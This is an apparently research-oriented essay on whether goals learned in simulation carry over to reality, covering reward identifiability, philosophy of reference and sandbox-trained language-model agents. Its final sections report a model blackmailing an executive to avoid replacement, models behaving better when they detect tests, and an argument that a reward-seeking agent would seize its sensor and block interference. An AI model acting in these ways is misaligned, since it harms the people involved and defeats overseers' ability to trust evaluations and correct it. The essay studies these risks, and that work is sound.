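(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹ R ≥ 0

Here R lists the reward of each state, P_π and P_a hold the transition probabilities under the policy and under action a, I is the identity matrix, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The condition means that, in every state, following the policy must be at least as good as taking action a once and then following the policy. A reward of zero everywhere always satisfies this, so observers can never rule out that the agent has no preferences and happens to act this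 way.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, divide this ambiguity into two kinds. The first, representational unidentifiability, arises because some changes to the reward, such as doubling it or adding 5 everywhere, don't change what an agent would do in any environment. They argue that this kind can be ignored. The kind that matters is experimental unidentifiability, where two rewards explain the behaviour seen so far but would lead to different behaviour elsewhere.

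Their example is an agent in a grid that always takes the shortest path to square x. The agent may be rewarded only at x, or it may also get a small reward at square y, which lies on some of the shortest paths. An experimenter can test this by moving the walls. In one arrangement, the agent goes to y instead of x when y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11, so the experimenter can infer that y has some value and roughly how much.

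An experimenter who can impose any transition probabilities on a fixed set of states can recover the whole reward function, up to scale and a constant, to within any chosen error ε. The number of experiments grows only with log(d/ε), where d is the number of states. The experimenter offers the agent a choice between staying in a state and taking a gamble between the best and worst states, then adjusts the odds until the agent's preference changes. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch prove that behaviour in sufficiently different environments can also identify the reward of an agent whose choices are partly random.

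These results are encouraging for domain randomization, which also varies the environment, but they apply to a fixed set of states. To identify a conditional objective, the set would have to contain both "cube turned in simulation" and "cube turned in reality", and the experimenter would have to offer the agent a choice involving the second, which is impossible in a simulator. Amin and Singh think unlimited control is unrealistic. They note that the best anyone could do with a restricted list of environments is try them all, which here would mean trying only simulations.

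Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out what remains unknown even with infinite data. One kind of ambiguity is potential shaping, which produces a new reward from an old one by

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

for any function Φ of the state. Earlier researchers had proved that this never changes which policies are optimal. For a single target, and ignoring discounting and the way attempts end, the angle term in the cube's reward has this form, with Φ equal to minus the angle. Optimal behaviour would therefore reveal almost nothing about whether a policy values progress towards the target or only arrival.

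Recordings of a policy's behaviour in a sandbox also do not constrain the reward for transitions that the policy could never reach there, at least if the policy takes every action some of the time. Every transition on a laboratory bench is unreachable from inside a simulator. Skalse and colleagues remark that when two environments have very different reachable states, the reward an algorithm learns for the second depends mostly on the algorithm's inductive bias, its built-in tendency to prefer some solutions to others.

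They also prove that rewards that explain the same behaviour in simulation can have different averages in the real world, even when the transition probabilities differ only slightly. Suppose an action in simulation leads to outcome 1 or outcome 2, each half the time, and both are worth 1. A reward of 101 for the first outcome and −99 for the second has the same average and explains the same behaviour. If the real probabilities are 60% and 40%, the true reward still averages 1, but the other averages 21. They show that the alternative reward can be chosen to give any real-world averages at all, for every state and action whose transition probabilities have changed. This ambiguity disappears if the reward depends only on the state and action, and not on the outcome, though the one about unreachable transitions remains.

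All these theorems are about an observer who infers a reward. They apply to reinforcement learning only by analogy, because training adjusts a policy.

### The three readings of the cube, with numbers

A hardware trial is an experiment from outside the list, since it puts the policy in a real environment. It can therefore do something that training cannot. Bayes' rule gives a way to work out how much:

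probability of an objective after the trial ∝ (probability before) × (probability of the observed behaviour under that objective)

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* uses the same rule to define which behavioural objectives an observer should infer. Here, the observation is that the hand turns a real cube to its target, and the candidates are the state-entry, shared-feature and conditional readings. The numbers below are illustrative.

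| Reading | Before the trial | Chance of turning the cube (reactive policy) | After the trial | Chance of turning the cube (policy that models its inputs) | After the trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-entry | 45% | 60% | 49% | 5% | 7% |
| Shared-feature | 45% | 60% | 49% | 60% | 84% |
| Conditional | 10% | 6% | 1% | 30% | 9% |

A reactive policy turns its inputs, and perhaps its memory of them, into movements without representing where they came from. The hand receives a number for the remaining rotation. If training has taught it to respond to that number in a certain way, it responds in the same way on the bench, whether one describes its objective as being about the table entry or about the cube. The chance of success is therefore the same 60% on both readings, and the trial leaves them level. More trials don't help, because equal probabilities stay equal however often one multiplies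 them. (The description "reduce the number", a goal about the input itself, would fit just as well.)

The 6% for the conditional reading is based on the assumptions that some cue on the bench triggers the policy's other goal and that one in ten such goals involves turning the cube. The trial is strong evidence against this reading. Without such a cue, the conditional objective would produce the same behavior as the shared-feature one, and the two would differ only in how we describe them.

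The last two columns describe an agent that does model where its observations come from. It can work out that the bench has no state table, so if it cared only about table entries, it would have no reason to turn the cube. The 5% allows for it turning the cube anyway, out of habit or because it mistakenly believes a table still exists. For this agent, a successful trial strongly favours the shared-feature reading over the state-entry one.

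The probability of the conditional reading falls only from 10% to 9%. An agent that models its situation may realise that engineers are watching and turn the cube for that reason, so the example supposes that half of such agents would do so. An agent that cared about table entries might also perform for the engineers, to get them to run more simulations. If it did so reliably, the trial would no longer distinguish the first two readings either. Transfer could therefore best distinguish the readings in agents whose behaviour in a trial is also hardest to take at face value.

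### How far simplicity counts against the conditional reading

The example gave the conditional reading a starting probability of 10% without any reason. One might argue for a much lower figure because a conditional objective is more complicated. A common way to express this is to let the prior probability of an objective fall by half for every extra bit needed to describe it:

P(objective) ∝ 2^(−L)

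where L is the length of the description in bits. A conditional objective has to specify the original goal, the other goal and a test for which one applies:

L(conditional) = L(original goal) + L(other goal) + L(test)

If the other goal takes 3 bits and the test 4, the conditional objective is 2⁷ = 128 times less likely than the original goal alone. The trial of the agent that models its inputs would then raise the odds in favour of the shared-feature reading from 128:1 to 256:1, compared with 9:1 in the table.

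This overstates the case, because the factor of 128 applies to one particular alternative goal. The worry is that the system might pursue *some* other goal in reality, and there are many candidates. If no goal's description is the beginning of another's, the values of 2^(−L) for all goals add up to at most 1, by a standard result in information theory called the Kraft inequality. The penalty on the conditional objectives as a group may therefore come from little more than the length of the test. If the test takes 4 bits, the group may be as little as 16 times less likely than the original goal.

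The test can also require fewer additional bits. A network trained only in simulation gains nothing from such a test, so the full number of bits applies. A network that already distinguishes simulation from reality for another purpose, as the cotrained robots did, may need only about one bit to connect that signal to its choice of goal. The odds before any trial could then be about 2 to 1.

A preference for simple objectives also needs its own support, because it assumes that training more easily finds policies whose objectives are simple in the network's own terms. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* states a similar expectation, that learned proxies will tend to rely on features the network's inductive biases favour, or to provide more frequent reward than the intended goal. The work it cites on such biases concerns neural networks in general, not goals in agents that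 can recognise a simulator. CoinRun also showed that the feature that is easier to learn need not be the right one.

Simplicity gives little reason to choose between the state-entry reading and the shared-feature reading. A policy that has only seen simulated cubes may have one internal state that fits both readings, and its network need not make either description longer than the other. The argument is therefore strongest for simple robots that cannot tell simulation from reality, where it is least needed, and it weakens as systems learn more about how they were trained.

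### Robust agents and causal models

Theory also gives positive reasons to expect learning to pick out features that simulation and reality share. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves one relevant theorem. A causal model specifies which variables influence which others, and so what would happen if something changed one of them. Suppose the value of an agent's decision depends on such variables, and the agent would choose optimally under every change in a large class of changes to them. The theorem shows that the agent's choices then contain enough information to reconstruct the causal model of everything that affects its reward. If the agent is only nearly optimal, its choices allow an approximate reconstruction.

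The proof resembles Amin and Singh's gambles. It considers mixtures of two altered versions of the environment. As the proportion changes, the agent's best decision switches at some point, which shows how the two versions compare. Enough of these switching points determine the probabilities in the model. The agent must therefore have learned those probabilities in some form, because otherwise its decisions could not switch in the right places.

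Domain randomization also varies the causes of success, such as friction and mass. The theorem suggests that a policy which does well under enough of these changes must reflect how those causes work. Low friction makes objects slip both in a good simulator and on a real bench, so the theorem gives some theoretical support to the idea that training under varied conditions makes policies depend on features that simulation and reality share.

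The theorem has several limits as evidence about the cube:

- It requires near-optimal choices under a very wide class of changes, including ones much more drastic than a different friction value. The cube-turning hand is not close to that.
- In its original form, it excludes decisions that alter the variables on which reward depends. Fingers that turn a cube do exactly that. Richens and colleagues proved a related result in 2025 for agents that act over many steps, but it assumes that the agent fully observes its environment and can achieve many different goals.
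- It says that one could reconstruct a model from the agent's choices, which is weaker than finding a separate, readable model inside its network.

A more basic limit is that the theorem takes the agent's reward as given and derives only what the agent must know about the world. Knowing how friction works is useful for any goal that involves holding things. A good causal model could even make it easier for an agent to have a conditional objective, because a sufficiently complete model would include the process that generates the agent's observations, and therefore the difference between a camera and a simulator.

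### The natural abstraction hypothesis

A second positive reason comes from the natural abstraction hypothesis, which the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth set out in 2021. Most details of a physical system have no noticeable effect far away. A wooden cube contains an enormous number of atoms, but predicting where it will roll requires little more than its size, mass, position and orientation. Wentworth conjectured that such short summaries exist for most systems, that they largely match people's everyday concepts, and that a wide variety of learning systems would arrive at roughly the same ones.

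If so, simulators are well suited to teaching concepts that apply elsewhere. A physics simulator omits atoms but represents the high-level properties that summarise them, so a network trained on simulated cubes would tend to learn the same concept of orientation that applies to wooden ones. This would support the claim about concepts that Ngo's argument depends on.

The hypothesis remains a conjecture. In a 2023 review, Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner judged that the theorems proved so far did not support several of its main claims, and called for more experiments. In mazes with coloured shapes, a new random seed could change which feature a network followed, which is not encouraging for the hypothesis. But those were small networks in a very simple world, and colour and shape are both natural concepts, so the networks differed over which natural concept to pursue.

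That distinction limits what the hypothesis could establish even if it is true. "The right-hand end of the level" is as natural a concept as "the coin", and "while I am in a simulation" may also be natural for a system that has encountered many simulations. Convergence on shared concepts would make it more likely that a system trained in a sandbox can represent things outside it, but which of those concepts its objective uses would still depend on the training and its biases.

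## What philosophical accounts of reference say about a goal learned in simulation

Even if a network trained on simulated cubes learns a natural concept of orientation, that concept might apply only to the cubes the network practised on, or to any cube anywhere. Philosophical theories of reference imply different answers for the robot hand.

Philosophers developed these theories mainly for human words and beliefs, so applying them to a robot policy is somewhat loose. Asking what an objective refers to means asking what would satisfy it. This could be a table entry with the right value, a wooden cube in the right position, or either one.

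### The brain in a vat

In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), the philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a brain that has always been in a vat, with its nerve endings wired to a computer that simulates a world. The brain has thoughts it would express with the word "tree". Putnam denied that these thoughts could be about real trees merely because they resemble our thoughts about trees. He argued similarly that a line an ant happens to trace in the sand doesn't depict Winston Churchill just because it looks like him.

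The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Brain in a Vat Argument* gives the causal constraint behind this argument: a term refers to an object only if there is an appropriate causal connection between the two. Real trees played no part in the brain's use of "tree", so if the word refers to anything, it refers to something in the computer, such as the part of the program that produces the brain's experiences of trees.

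The hand's policy was trained only on simulated cubes. On a simple causal account of reference, its objective is therefore about simulated cubes, and a real wooden cube does not satisfy it. This is close to the state-entry reading.

One could object that wooden cubes did influence the policy indirectly, because engineers measured a real cube and built the simulated one to match. Historians connect a modern reader to Napoleon in much the same way. The causal constraint doesn't settle whether such a chain is "appropriate". *Brains in vats, causal constraints on reference and semantic externalism* (2016) points out that Putnam's argument needs only this constraint, which is weaker than a full causal theory of reference. Chalmers (2003), in *The Matrix as Metaphysics*, notes that some terms refer to nothing despite rich causal connections, such as "phlogiston", the substance that early chemists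 thought burning things gave off. So the hand's objective might fail to refer even inside the simulator.

The order in which a system learns also matters. Chalmers describes someone who lived an ordinary life until yesterday, when an unseen party connected him to a simulation in which he flies to Las Vegas. His thought that he is in Las Vegas is false, because his concepts still refer to the world where he acquired them, and the thought is therefore about the real city. The vision-language-action model that stacked bowls and placed cups is in a similar position, since parts of it learned from real images and text before it practised in simulation. Its concept of a cup would be about real cups, even while it practised on simulated ones. Causal accounts therefore imply opposite conclusions about two robots that both transferred a skill from simulation to reality.

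### Slow switching

The hand moves in the opposite direction, from simulation to reality. Philosophers have discussed a comparable move using Twin Earth, Putnam's imaginary planet that is just like Earth except that the liquid in its lakes, XYZ, is chemically different from water. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism and Self-Knowledge* describes a thought experiment from the late 1980s in which secret agents move a man called Oscar from Earth to Twin Earth in his sleep, and he notices nothing. At first his word "water" still refers to the water on Earth. Many philosophers think that it gradually comes to refer to XYZ, because he now drinks XYZ, bathes in it and talks about it with his neighbours.

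If the analogy holds, a zero-shot trial happens too early for any such shift. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg proposes interpreting Oscar's words by his present surroundings unless there is a special reason not to, and having just arrived is such a reason. The hand succeeds within seconds of first touching a real cube. On a causal account, its behaviour therefore transfers before its reference does, so its success can't be evidence that its objective already covers wooden cubes.

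It is also unclear what would complete the switch. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Variations on Slow Switching*, Jane Heal argues that Oscar has to remember and recognise samples from the new planet, which then become his standard for what counts as water. The hand can't do this, because its weights stay fixed on the bench and its memory covers little more than the current attempt. However long it turned wooden cubes, none of them would become a standard. A robot that kept learning on hardware might make the switch.

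Philosophers also disagree about which concepts Oscar ends up with. He may lose his old concept, keep it for childhood memories and use a new one when he orders a drink, or have a single concept that covers both liquids. There may also be no fact about which concept he uses. The two-concept view gives a mild form of the conditional reading, in which a robot's objective could be about simulated cubes in the simulator and wooden cubes on the bench, but the robot would just turn cubes in both settings.

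### Virtual objects and concepts that carry over

Putnam's account leaves open what kind of thing a simulated cube is. In Chalmers's view, someone who has always lived in a simulation isn't massively deceived. When such a person thinks "I have hair", the thought is true and refers to virtual hair, which consists of patterns of bits in the computer. In *The Virtual and the Real*, Chalmers (2018) defends a similar position about virtual reality, which he calls "virtual digitalism". He argues that virtual objects are real digital objects, not fictions. He develops the position at length in his 2022 book *Reality+*.

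On the state-entry reading, an objective learned in simulation can still be about something real, because an entry in the simulator's table exists in the memory of a physical machine. Such an objective has no bearing on wooden cubes, but the entry is part of the same world as the cubes.

Chalmers also distinguishes between concepts by how much they depend on the thinker's surroundings. "Water", "hair" and "Tucson" refer to different things inside and outside a simulation, while "friend", "action", "cause" and "two" arguably mean the same in both. He calls the latter terms semantically neutral. For example, two virtual cubes are two things in the same sense that two wooden cubes are. An objective that used only neutral concepts would therefore keep its meaning when transferred from simulation to reality.

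Orientation is a spatial concept, and Chalmers doubts that spatial concepts are neutral. He cites Brad Thompson's thought experiments, in which people on a "Doubled Earth" use "one metre" for a length that we would call two metres, and people in an "El Greco World" use "square" for what we would call a rectangle. On this view, a spatial term refers to whatever in the thinker's surroundings produces the relevant spatial experiences. Chalmers calls this approach "spatial functionalism" and defends it against critics in *The Virtual as the Digital* (2020). A simulated cube would then have a virtual counterpart of orientation, rather than the same property as a wooden cube.

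The two properties could still play the same role. Chalmers separates two kinds of content in a thought such as "water is wet". One depends on the environment and concerns H₂O on Earth but XYZ on Twin Earth. The other is the same for a person and their Twin Earth duplicate, and roughly concerns whatever watery-looking stuff is around them. For the hand's goal, the second kind of content would concern whatever supplies the rotation input and responds to the fingers as expected, which is a digital object in the simulator and a wooden cube on the bench.

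This is probably the best philosophical support for the shared-feature reading, since it explains how one objective could cover both cubes despite their having little in common physically. But a role can be too easy to fill. The game-playing agent that tried to reach the small pictures of keys may have had a concept defined by a role that the pictures filled.

Whether a particular feature carries over also depends on what the simulator implements. Juul (2019), in *Virtual Reality*, discusses Chalmers's claim that a virtual calculator is a real calculator because it really calculates. Juul objects that virtual environments always implement their source material selectively. A simulated Rubik's Cube, for example, can really be solved, because being solved depends only on how the colours are arranged, but the stickiness of a worn plastic face has no exact counterpart unless someone programs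 one. The structural account therefore has to be applied to each feature separately, and it gives a clearer answer about whether a puzzle is solved than about whether a grip is firm.

Robot simulators also differ from the simulated worlds in Chalmers's original argument, which track every particle. The hand's simulator tracks only a few medium-sized objects in one small place. Chalmers thinks that a simulation without microphysics could still amount to a real world of larger objects, but he requires the simulated objects to be connected in the right way to someone's experiences. He calls a computation that lacks this connection simply a simulation, and the robot hand is not known to have any experiences. Beisbart (2019), in *Virtual Realism*, challenges Chalmers's view by arguing that, if it is sound, it should also apply to objects in scientific computer simulations, which robot simulators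 closely resemble.

### What training selected for

The philosophers Fred Dretske and Ruth Millikan developed accounts of reference based on function. A heart both pumps blood and makes a noise, but it exists because earlier hearts pumped blood, so pumping is its function. Dretske applies this idea to internal states by arguing that when learning recruits a state to control behaviour because it indicates some condition, the state acquires the function of indicating that condition. For Millikan, a state's content is the condition that had to hold in past cases for the parts of the system that use the state to succeed in the normal way.

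One advantage of these accounts is that they allow for mistakes. A frog that snaps at a lead pellet has misrepresented it as food, since pellets never helped its ancestors survive. These accounts also seem well suited to trained networks, because training is a selection process and engineers can record every step.

Training rewarded the hand's policy for reducing the angle in the simulator's table, never for turning a wooden cube. The most direct conclusion is therefore that the policy's function is to reduce that angle.

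However, the engineers did some of the selecting as well as the learning algorithm, since during their months of tuning they kept what worked on real cubes and discarded what didn't. If their selection counts, the hand has acquired some function that concerns wooden cubes. Whether it should count is debatable, because the engineers mainly chose simulators and training methods, not individual states inside the policy. A policy never tested on hardware would have much less of this history of selection.

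### The disjunction problem

Suppose a man sees a cow on a dark night and thinks "horse". On a crude causal account, his concept is about whatever causes him to use it, so it would be about horses or cows on dark nights, and he would have made no mistake. This is the disjunction problem, which the philosopher Jerry Fodor pressed against causal accounts in the 1980s.

Dretske had earlier proposed counting only the causes that operate while someone is learning a concept. Fodor objected that there is no principled line between learning a concept and using it. He added that a cow on a dark night would have triggered the concept during learning too, if one had turned up. The first objection is weak for the robot hand, since engineers know exactly when training stopped, but the second still applies. If the training run had included an episode with the real hand and cube, with a measured angle and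 a reward, the policy would probably have turned the cube and earned the reward. It is hard to see why the objective should exclude wooden cubes only because none turned up in training.

Fodor's own solution was asymmetric dependence. Cows on dark nights trigger the concept "horse" only because horses do, but horses would trigger it even if cows never did, so the concept is about horses.

Wooden cubes trigger the right finger movements in the robot hand only because the policy learned them from simulated cubes, so the wooden cube resembles the cow. But Fodor meant the dependence to hold among a thinker's present dispositions, not in how they arose. The finished policy would still respond to simulated cubes if someone unplugged the cameras, and to wooden cubes if someone deleted the simulator. Neither connection depends on the other, but both depend on the policy's response to the number that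 gives the remaining rotation, so by Fodor's test the goal arguably refers to the number itself.

### The distality problem

The distality problem is that a state could be about any link in the causal chain that produces it. It differs from the disjunction problem, which concerns different things that can cause the same state. When a frog snaps at a fly, light from the fly produces a small dark speck in the frog's view and a pattern on its retina, and the pattern triggers the snap. The frog's internal state could be about the fly, the speck or the retinal pattern. For the hand, the links are the cube's orientation, the camera readings and the number that reaches the policy.

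On Millikan's account, the frog's perceptual state refers to food, because catching specks kept its ancestors alive only when the specks were food. By the same reasoning, the hand's goal refers to the angle in the table, because only that angle determined the reward.

Dretske suggested judging what an internal state is about by looking at how many routes lead to it. If an animal can recognise food by sight, smell or touch, no single pattern of stimulation is common to all three, so the state is more plausibly about the food. The cube policy fails this test because it gets the remaining rotation through one number. The peg-inserting robot that used both cameras and fingertip sensors does better, since it could keep working when its fingers hid the peg. This gives some reason to think its behaviour was directed at the peg rather than an image of it.

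In a 2022 paper on advanced artificial agents, Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne describe a version of the distality problem that has practical consequences. They imagine a box that displays a number reporting how good the state of the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to an agent as its reward. The agent can explain its past rewards in two ways:

- On the distal model, reward equals the number that the box displays.
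- On the proximal model, reward equals the number that the camera sees.

The two models fit the agent's experience equally well until something comes between the camera and the box. The agent could test them by holding a piece of paper with a high number on it in front of the camera. Because the reward comes through the camera, the test would support the proximal model. An agent that wants as much reward as possible would then have a reason to take control of the camera and keep anyone from interfering. The argument assumes, among other things, that the agent plans well, can carry out such a test and wouldn't lose too much by running it.

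The argument is about agents that plan for future reward. The robot hand does not do this, and it cannot touch its cameras. But a more capable robot whose objective was about the measured angle might tilt the camera instead of turning the cube. Most robot simulators would not reveal such an objective, because they contain no camera that the policy can move.

### Goals stated in an outdated world model

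All these accounts take a system's concepts as given, but a capable system may revise its model of the world. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, examines what happens to a goal when a better model replaces the one that defines it. In the paper's example, an agent that has learned classical physics wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the motion of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model with no clearly defined atoms, its goal no longer determines which states are better. De Blanc calls this an "ontological crisis", where an ontology is the set of things and states in the agent's model.

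De Blanc's proposal is to translate each state of the new model into states of the old one. If φ(t | s) is the probability that new state s corresponds to old state t, then

U_new(s) = Σ_t φ(t | s) U_old(t)

where U is the value the agent gives to a state. To find φ, a search program looks for translations in both directions that let each model predict, as closely as possible, what the other predicts about the effects of the agent's actions and about its sensor readings.

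The paper tests this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. The agent can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. It then learns that there are five positions. In the best of ten runs, the program matched each end of the old corridor with the same end of the new one, and split the new middle position almost evenly between the two old inner ones. The right-hand end kept a value of 1 and every other position had 0, which is what most people would expect.

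The same translation would work less well for a goal about an inner position. If the agent had wanted to stand in the second position from the left, the translation would give the new second position a value of 1 and the new middle position a value of about 0.5, which had no basis in the original goal. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and impractical for large models.

Suppose, more speculatively, that an agent with a goal about cubes discovers that it is in a simulator. Its new model includes the computer running the simulator and some wooden cubes in the laboratory. The computer's memory responds to the agent's actions and affects what the agent senses, as the old model predicted the cubes would, but the wooden cubes do neither. A translation like De Blanc's would therefore attach the goal to the memory. If engineers then connected the agent to a real hand, the wooden cubes would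 begin to do both, and the best translation might attach the goal to them instead. So the same goal could end up directed at the computer's memory or at the wooden cubes, depending on when the agent revised its model.

A goal about the agent's own inputs would avoid the crisis, because the set of possible inputs stays the same whatever the agent comes to believe about their source. De Blanc rejects this solution because designers want changes in the world, and any reward signal is only a proxy for those changes that the agent may try to manipulate. A goal about inputs therefore gives the agent a reason to interfere with its sensors.

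Designers face the same translation in the opposite direction, which John Wentworth called the pointers problem in a 2020 essay. People value things like trees or a friend's happiness, which are variables in their own models of the world, not patterns of light or arrangements of particles. To pursue these values, an AI has to connect those variables to something in its own model, which may divide the world up differently. Some human variables may also correspond to nothing real, as phlogiston did. In the cube task, "the cube's orientation" is the designers' variable. The reward pointed to it only through the simulator's table, and the policy may not have formed a matching variable.

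### Which disagreements affect behaviour

The verdicts for the hand's first trial on the bench, as far as each account yields one, are as follows.

| Account | What the objective is about | What could change this |
|---|---|---|
| Causal (Putnam) | Simulated cubes | Learning from real cubes, either before simulated training or on the bench |
| Structural (Chalmers) | Whatever plays the cube's role, which on the bench is the wooden cube | A feature that the simulator does not implement |
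| Function-based (Dretske, Millikan) | The angle in the simulator's table | Counting the engineers' selection on hardware |
| Asymmetric dependence (Fodor) | The number that reaches the policy | A second source of information about the cube |
| Translation between models (De Blanc) | None for the hand, which has no explicit goal or world model to revise; probably the wooden cube for an agent that has both | Revising the model while still in the simulator |

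The hand moves its fingers the same way whether the wooden cube satisfies the objective, as the structural account holds, or the hand is making a lucky mistake, as the causal account holds. Similarly, in slow switching, Oscar keeps ordering the same drinks while the reference of his word changes over the months.

The choice between the number and the cube is different, at least for a system that can detect or create a gap between them. The choice between the table and the cube is also different for an agent that knows about both. Someone could offer the agent access to the simulator's memory and a wooden cube, and see which one it acts on. Goldberg's guidelines for Oscar give some weight to a similar test, which is whether he would disown an interpretation of his words after learning about the switch. Engineers could likewise tell a capable system that it has left the simulator and see whether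 it continues the task, though it might continue only because they are watching.

One might conclude that safety depends on a system's dispositions (what it would do in various circumstances) and that reference hardly matters. If two policies had identical weights, but one was trained in simulation and the other on real hardware, a causal account would imply that their objectives were about different things. Yet they would respond identically to every input, so if one were dangerous, the other would be too. Ngo's expectation that someone pulled out of a simulation would still want good food is also about dispositions, and it can be correct even if the person's word "food" had only ever referred to virtual food.

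Nobody can list everything a capable system would do, so engineers need a compact description that predicts its behaviour in situations they haven't tried. Two such descriptions, "it wants the cube turned" and "it wants the reading to be low", predict different actions once the system finds a new way to change the reading. A system that reasons about its own goals might also have to decide what they refer to. If it accepted Putnam's account, it might conclude that wooden cubes are irrelevant to its goal and try to get its simulator back.

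This reply is convincing for content that affects what a system does, such as the role an object has to fill or how the system would translate its goal into a new world model. It doesn't work for content that depends on history alone, because the two identical policies would still act alike. Even the system that accepted Putnam's account would act on its beliefs about its history, and it would act the same way if those beliefs were false.

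## Language-model agents trained in sandboxes and acting on real systems

A language-model agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a command line or a web browser, so its text output can run programs and change files. Developers train many of these agents in sandboxes and then deploy them on live systems. Unlike the robot hand, which nobody thinks has beliefs about where it is, these agents can write down whether they take a situation to be real. That brings them closer than any robot to the capable system in the argument from sim-to-real transfer.

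### Training in synthetic software environments

A language model first learns to predict a huge body of text, most of it written by people about the real world. Developers then train it to act, often by reinforcement learning on tasks such as repairing a program or filling in a spreadsheet:

1. The training software starts an isolated environment with the files and tools that the task needs.
2. The model reads the task, issues a command, reads the result and carries on until it submits an answer or uses up its budget.
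3. A grader, which may be a program or another model, scores the outcome.
4. The learning algorithm makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely.

In its technical report on an incident in July 2026, OpenAI describes environments of this kind. Each run had its own isolated container with a command line, Python, a browser and a way to install software. The company used these containers for training and evaluation.

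As in robotics, the policy trains where mistakes do little harm and then runs on real systems. The main difference is that a language model has concepts of the real world before its sandbox training begins. It has already learned about servers, companies and passwords from text, so its concept of a server does not come from the sandbox. If it then succeeds on a live machine, that is only weak evidence for Ngo's argument about concepts, as was the success of the robot model that had already learned about cups from real images.

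A sandbox and a live system are also more alike than a physics simulator and a physical test bench. A simulated cube has no weight, but a file in a sandbox is an ordinary file, and the command that deletes it would also delete it on a live machine. Nearly everything the agent learns to act on therefore exists in both settings. The score is the clearest counterpart to a simulator-specific variable, since a grader exists only where someone is training or testing the agent.

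Only network settings and access controls keep a sandboxed agent off the internet, and these can fail, whereas a simulated robot finger cannot touch a real laboratory bench.

### Domain randomization for tool use

Developers can vary an agent's tasks much as engineers vary a simulator's friction. In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) produced 3,522 altered versions of 199 tasks in which an agent reads a request and a list of tools and must call the right tool with the right inputs. They used 22 kinds of change, based on faults reported in real software or on published studies.

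Across 21 models, typing errors and rephrased requests lowered accuracy by less than 5 percentage points. Misleading information about the tools lowered it by about 40 points, and an error message after the first call lowered it by about 30. In the misleading cases, models typically erred by picking a tool whose name suggested it was fast or inexpensive, although its description listed a higher cost. Larger models were not reliably more robust.

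The team then trained a small, three-billion-parameter model on altered tasks instead of clean ones. They left the error messages out of training to test whether robustness would carry over to a kind of fault the model had not seen. The table compares the trained model with the same model before reinforcement learning and with a version that other researchers had trained on clean tasks.

| | Before reinforcement learning | Trained on clean tasks | Trained on altered tasks |
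|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean tasks | 60.8% | 63.8% | 64.3% |
| Drop with reworded text | 1.4 points | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| Drop with distracting tools | 19.5 | 14.3 | 14.7 |
| Drop with misleading information | 44.6 | 45.0 | 33.1 |
| Drop with an error after the first call | 23.7 | 31.5 | 23.1 |

The result in the last row surprised the researchers. Training on altered tasks reduced the drop caused by errors by about 27%, from 31.5 to 23.1 points, even though the training included no error messages. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to persistence. After an error, the model trained on clean tasks gave up in 380 cases and made a wrong call in 428, while the model trained on altered tasks gave up in about 240 and made a wrong call in about 460.

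The first column suggests a more modest interpretation. Before any reinforcement learning, errors lowered the model's score by 23.7 points, almost the same as after the varied training. Training on clean tasks seems to have made the model more brittle, and the varied training may mainly have prevented this. The improvement with misleading information is clearer, but in that case the model had practised on the same kinds of change.

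This benchmark measures competence, because an agent scores by calling the right tool whatever its objective. The real-world side is synthetic too, since a program generates the faults and no live service is involved. The experiment shows that domain randomization can help outside robotics, but it does not show what the agent's behaviour is directed at.

### Whether good conduct carries over

*Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, June 2026) measures disposition instead. The OpenAI team constructed conversations that put traits such as honesty, openness to correction and concern for human welfare under pressure. One kind of conversation, for example, might encourage a model to overstate a scientific conclusion. The team mixed a small share of these conversations into ordinary reinforcement learning and compared the resulting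 model with one trained from the same starting point with the same amount of computing.

The new model did better on 44 of 53 other evaluations, which covered topics including deception, harmful advice and the exploitation of flawed scoring. Two further experiments restricted the subject matter of the training. A model trained on good conduct only in conversations about health also improved on evaluations unrelated to health, and a model trained on everything except health and science improved on health evaluations.

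This is much closer to Ngo's claim than the tool-use result is. Training in one artificial setting changed the model's behavior in others, as we would expect if it had learned something like "be honest" rather than "be honest about medicine". Earlier work found that training a model to give bad medical advice or write insecure code can also make it misbehave much more widely.

The team also tried to undo the training. Prompting the models to adopt a harmful persona did less damage to the new model than to the comparison model, although both still responded to requests for more helpful answers. Further training on bad medical advice also did less damage, especially outside medicine. But the comparison model in that test had received no reinforcement learning, so the difference may not be due to the constructed conversations.

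All these results come from evaluations, so the gains could have come from a model that had learned to be honest or from one that had learned to be honest only in what looks like an evaluation of honesty. Unlike the robot hand, a language model may well be able to distinguish an evaluation from real use.

### Recognising a test

Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models which of 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets came from tests and which came from real use (*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*). Each model's score was how often it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real case, so guessing gives 0.5. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. Both the model and people did better on transcripts of agents at work than on ordinary chat. The *International AI Safety Report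 2026* describes the ability to tell tests from real use as increasingly common.

This gives a model the signal it would need to follow a conditional objective, though it might not act on that signal. Schoen and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, found evidence that models do act on it. When they altered the models' written reasoning, the models misbehaved covertly less often if the reasoning included awareness of being tested, and more often if that awareness was removed.

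In the main scenario of Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), a model manages email for a fictional company. It learns that an executive plans to replace it and that he is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. In one version, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to first consider whether the situation was real or a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it said the situation was a test.

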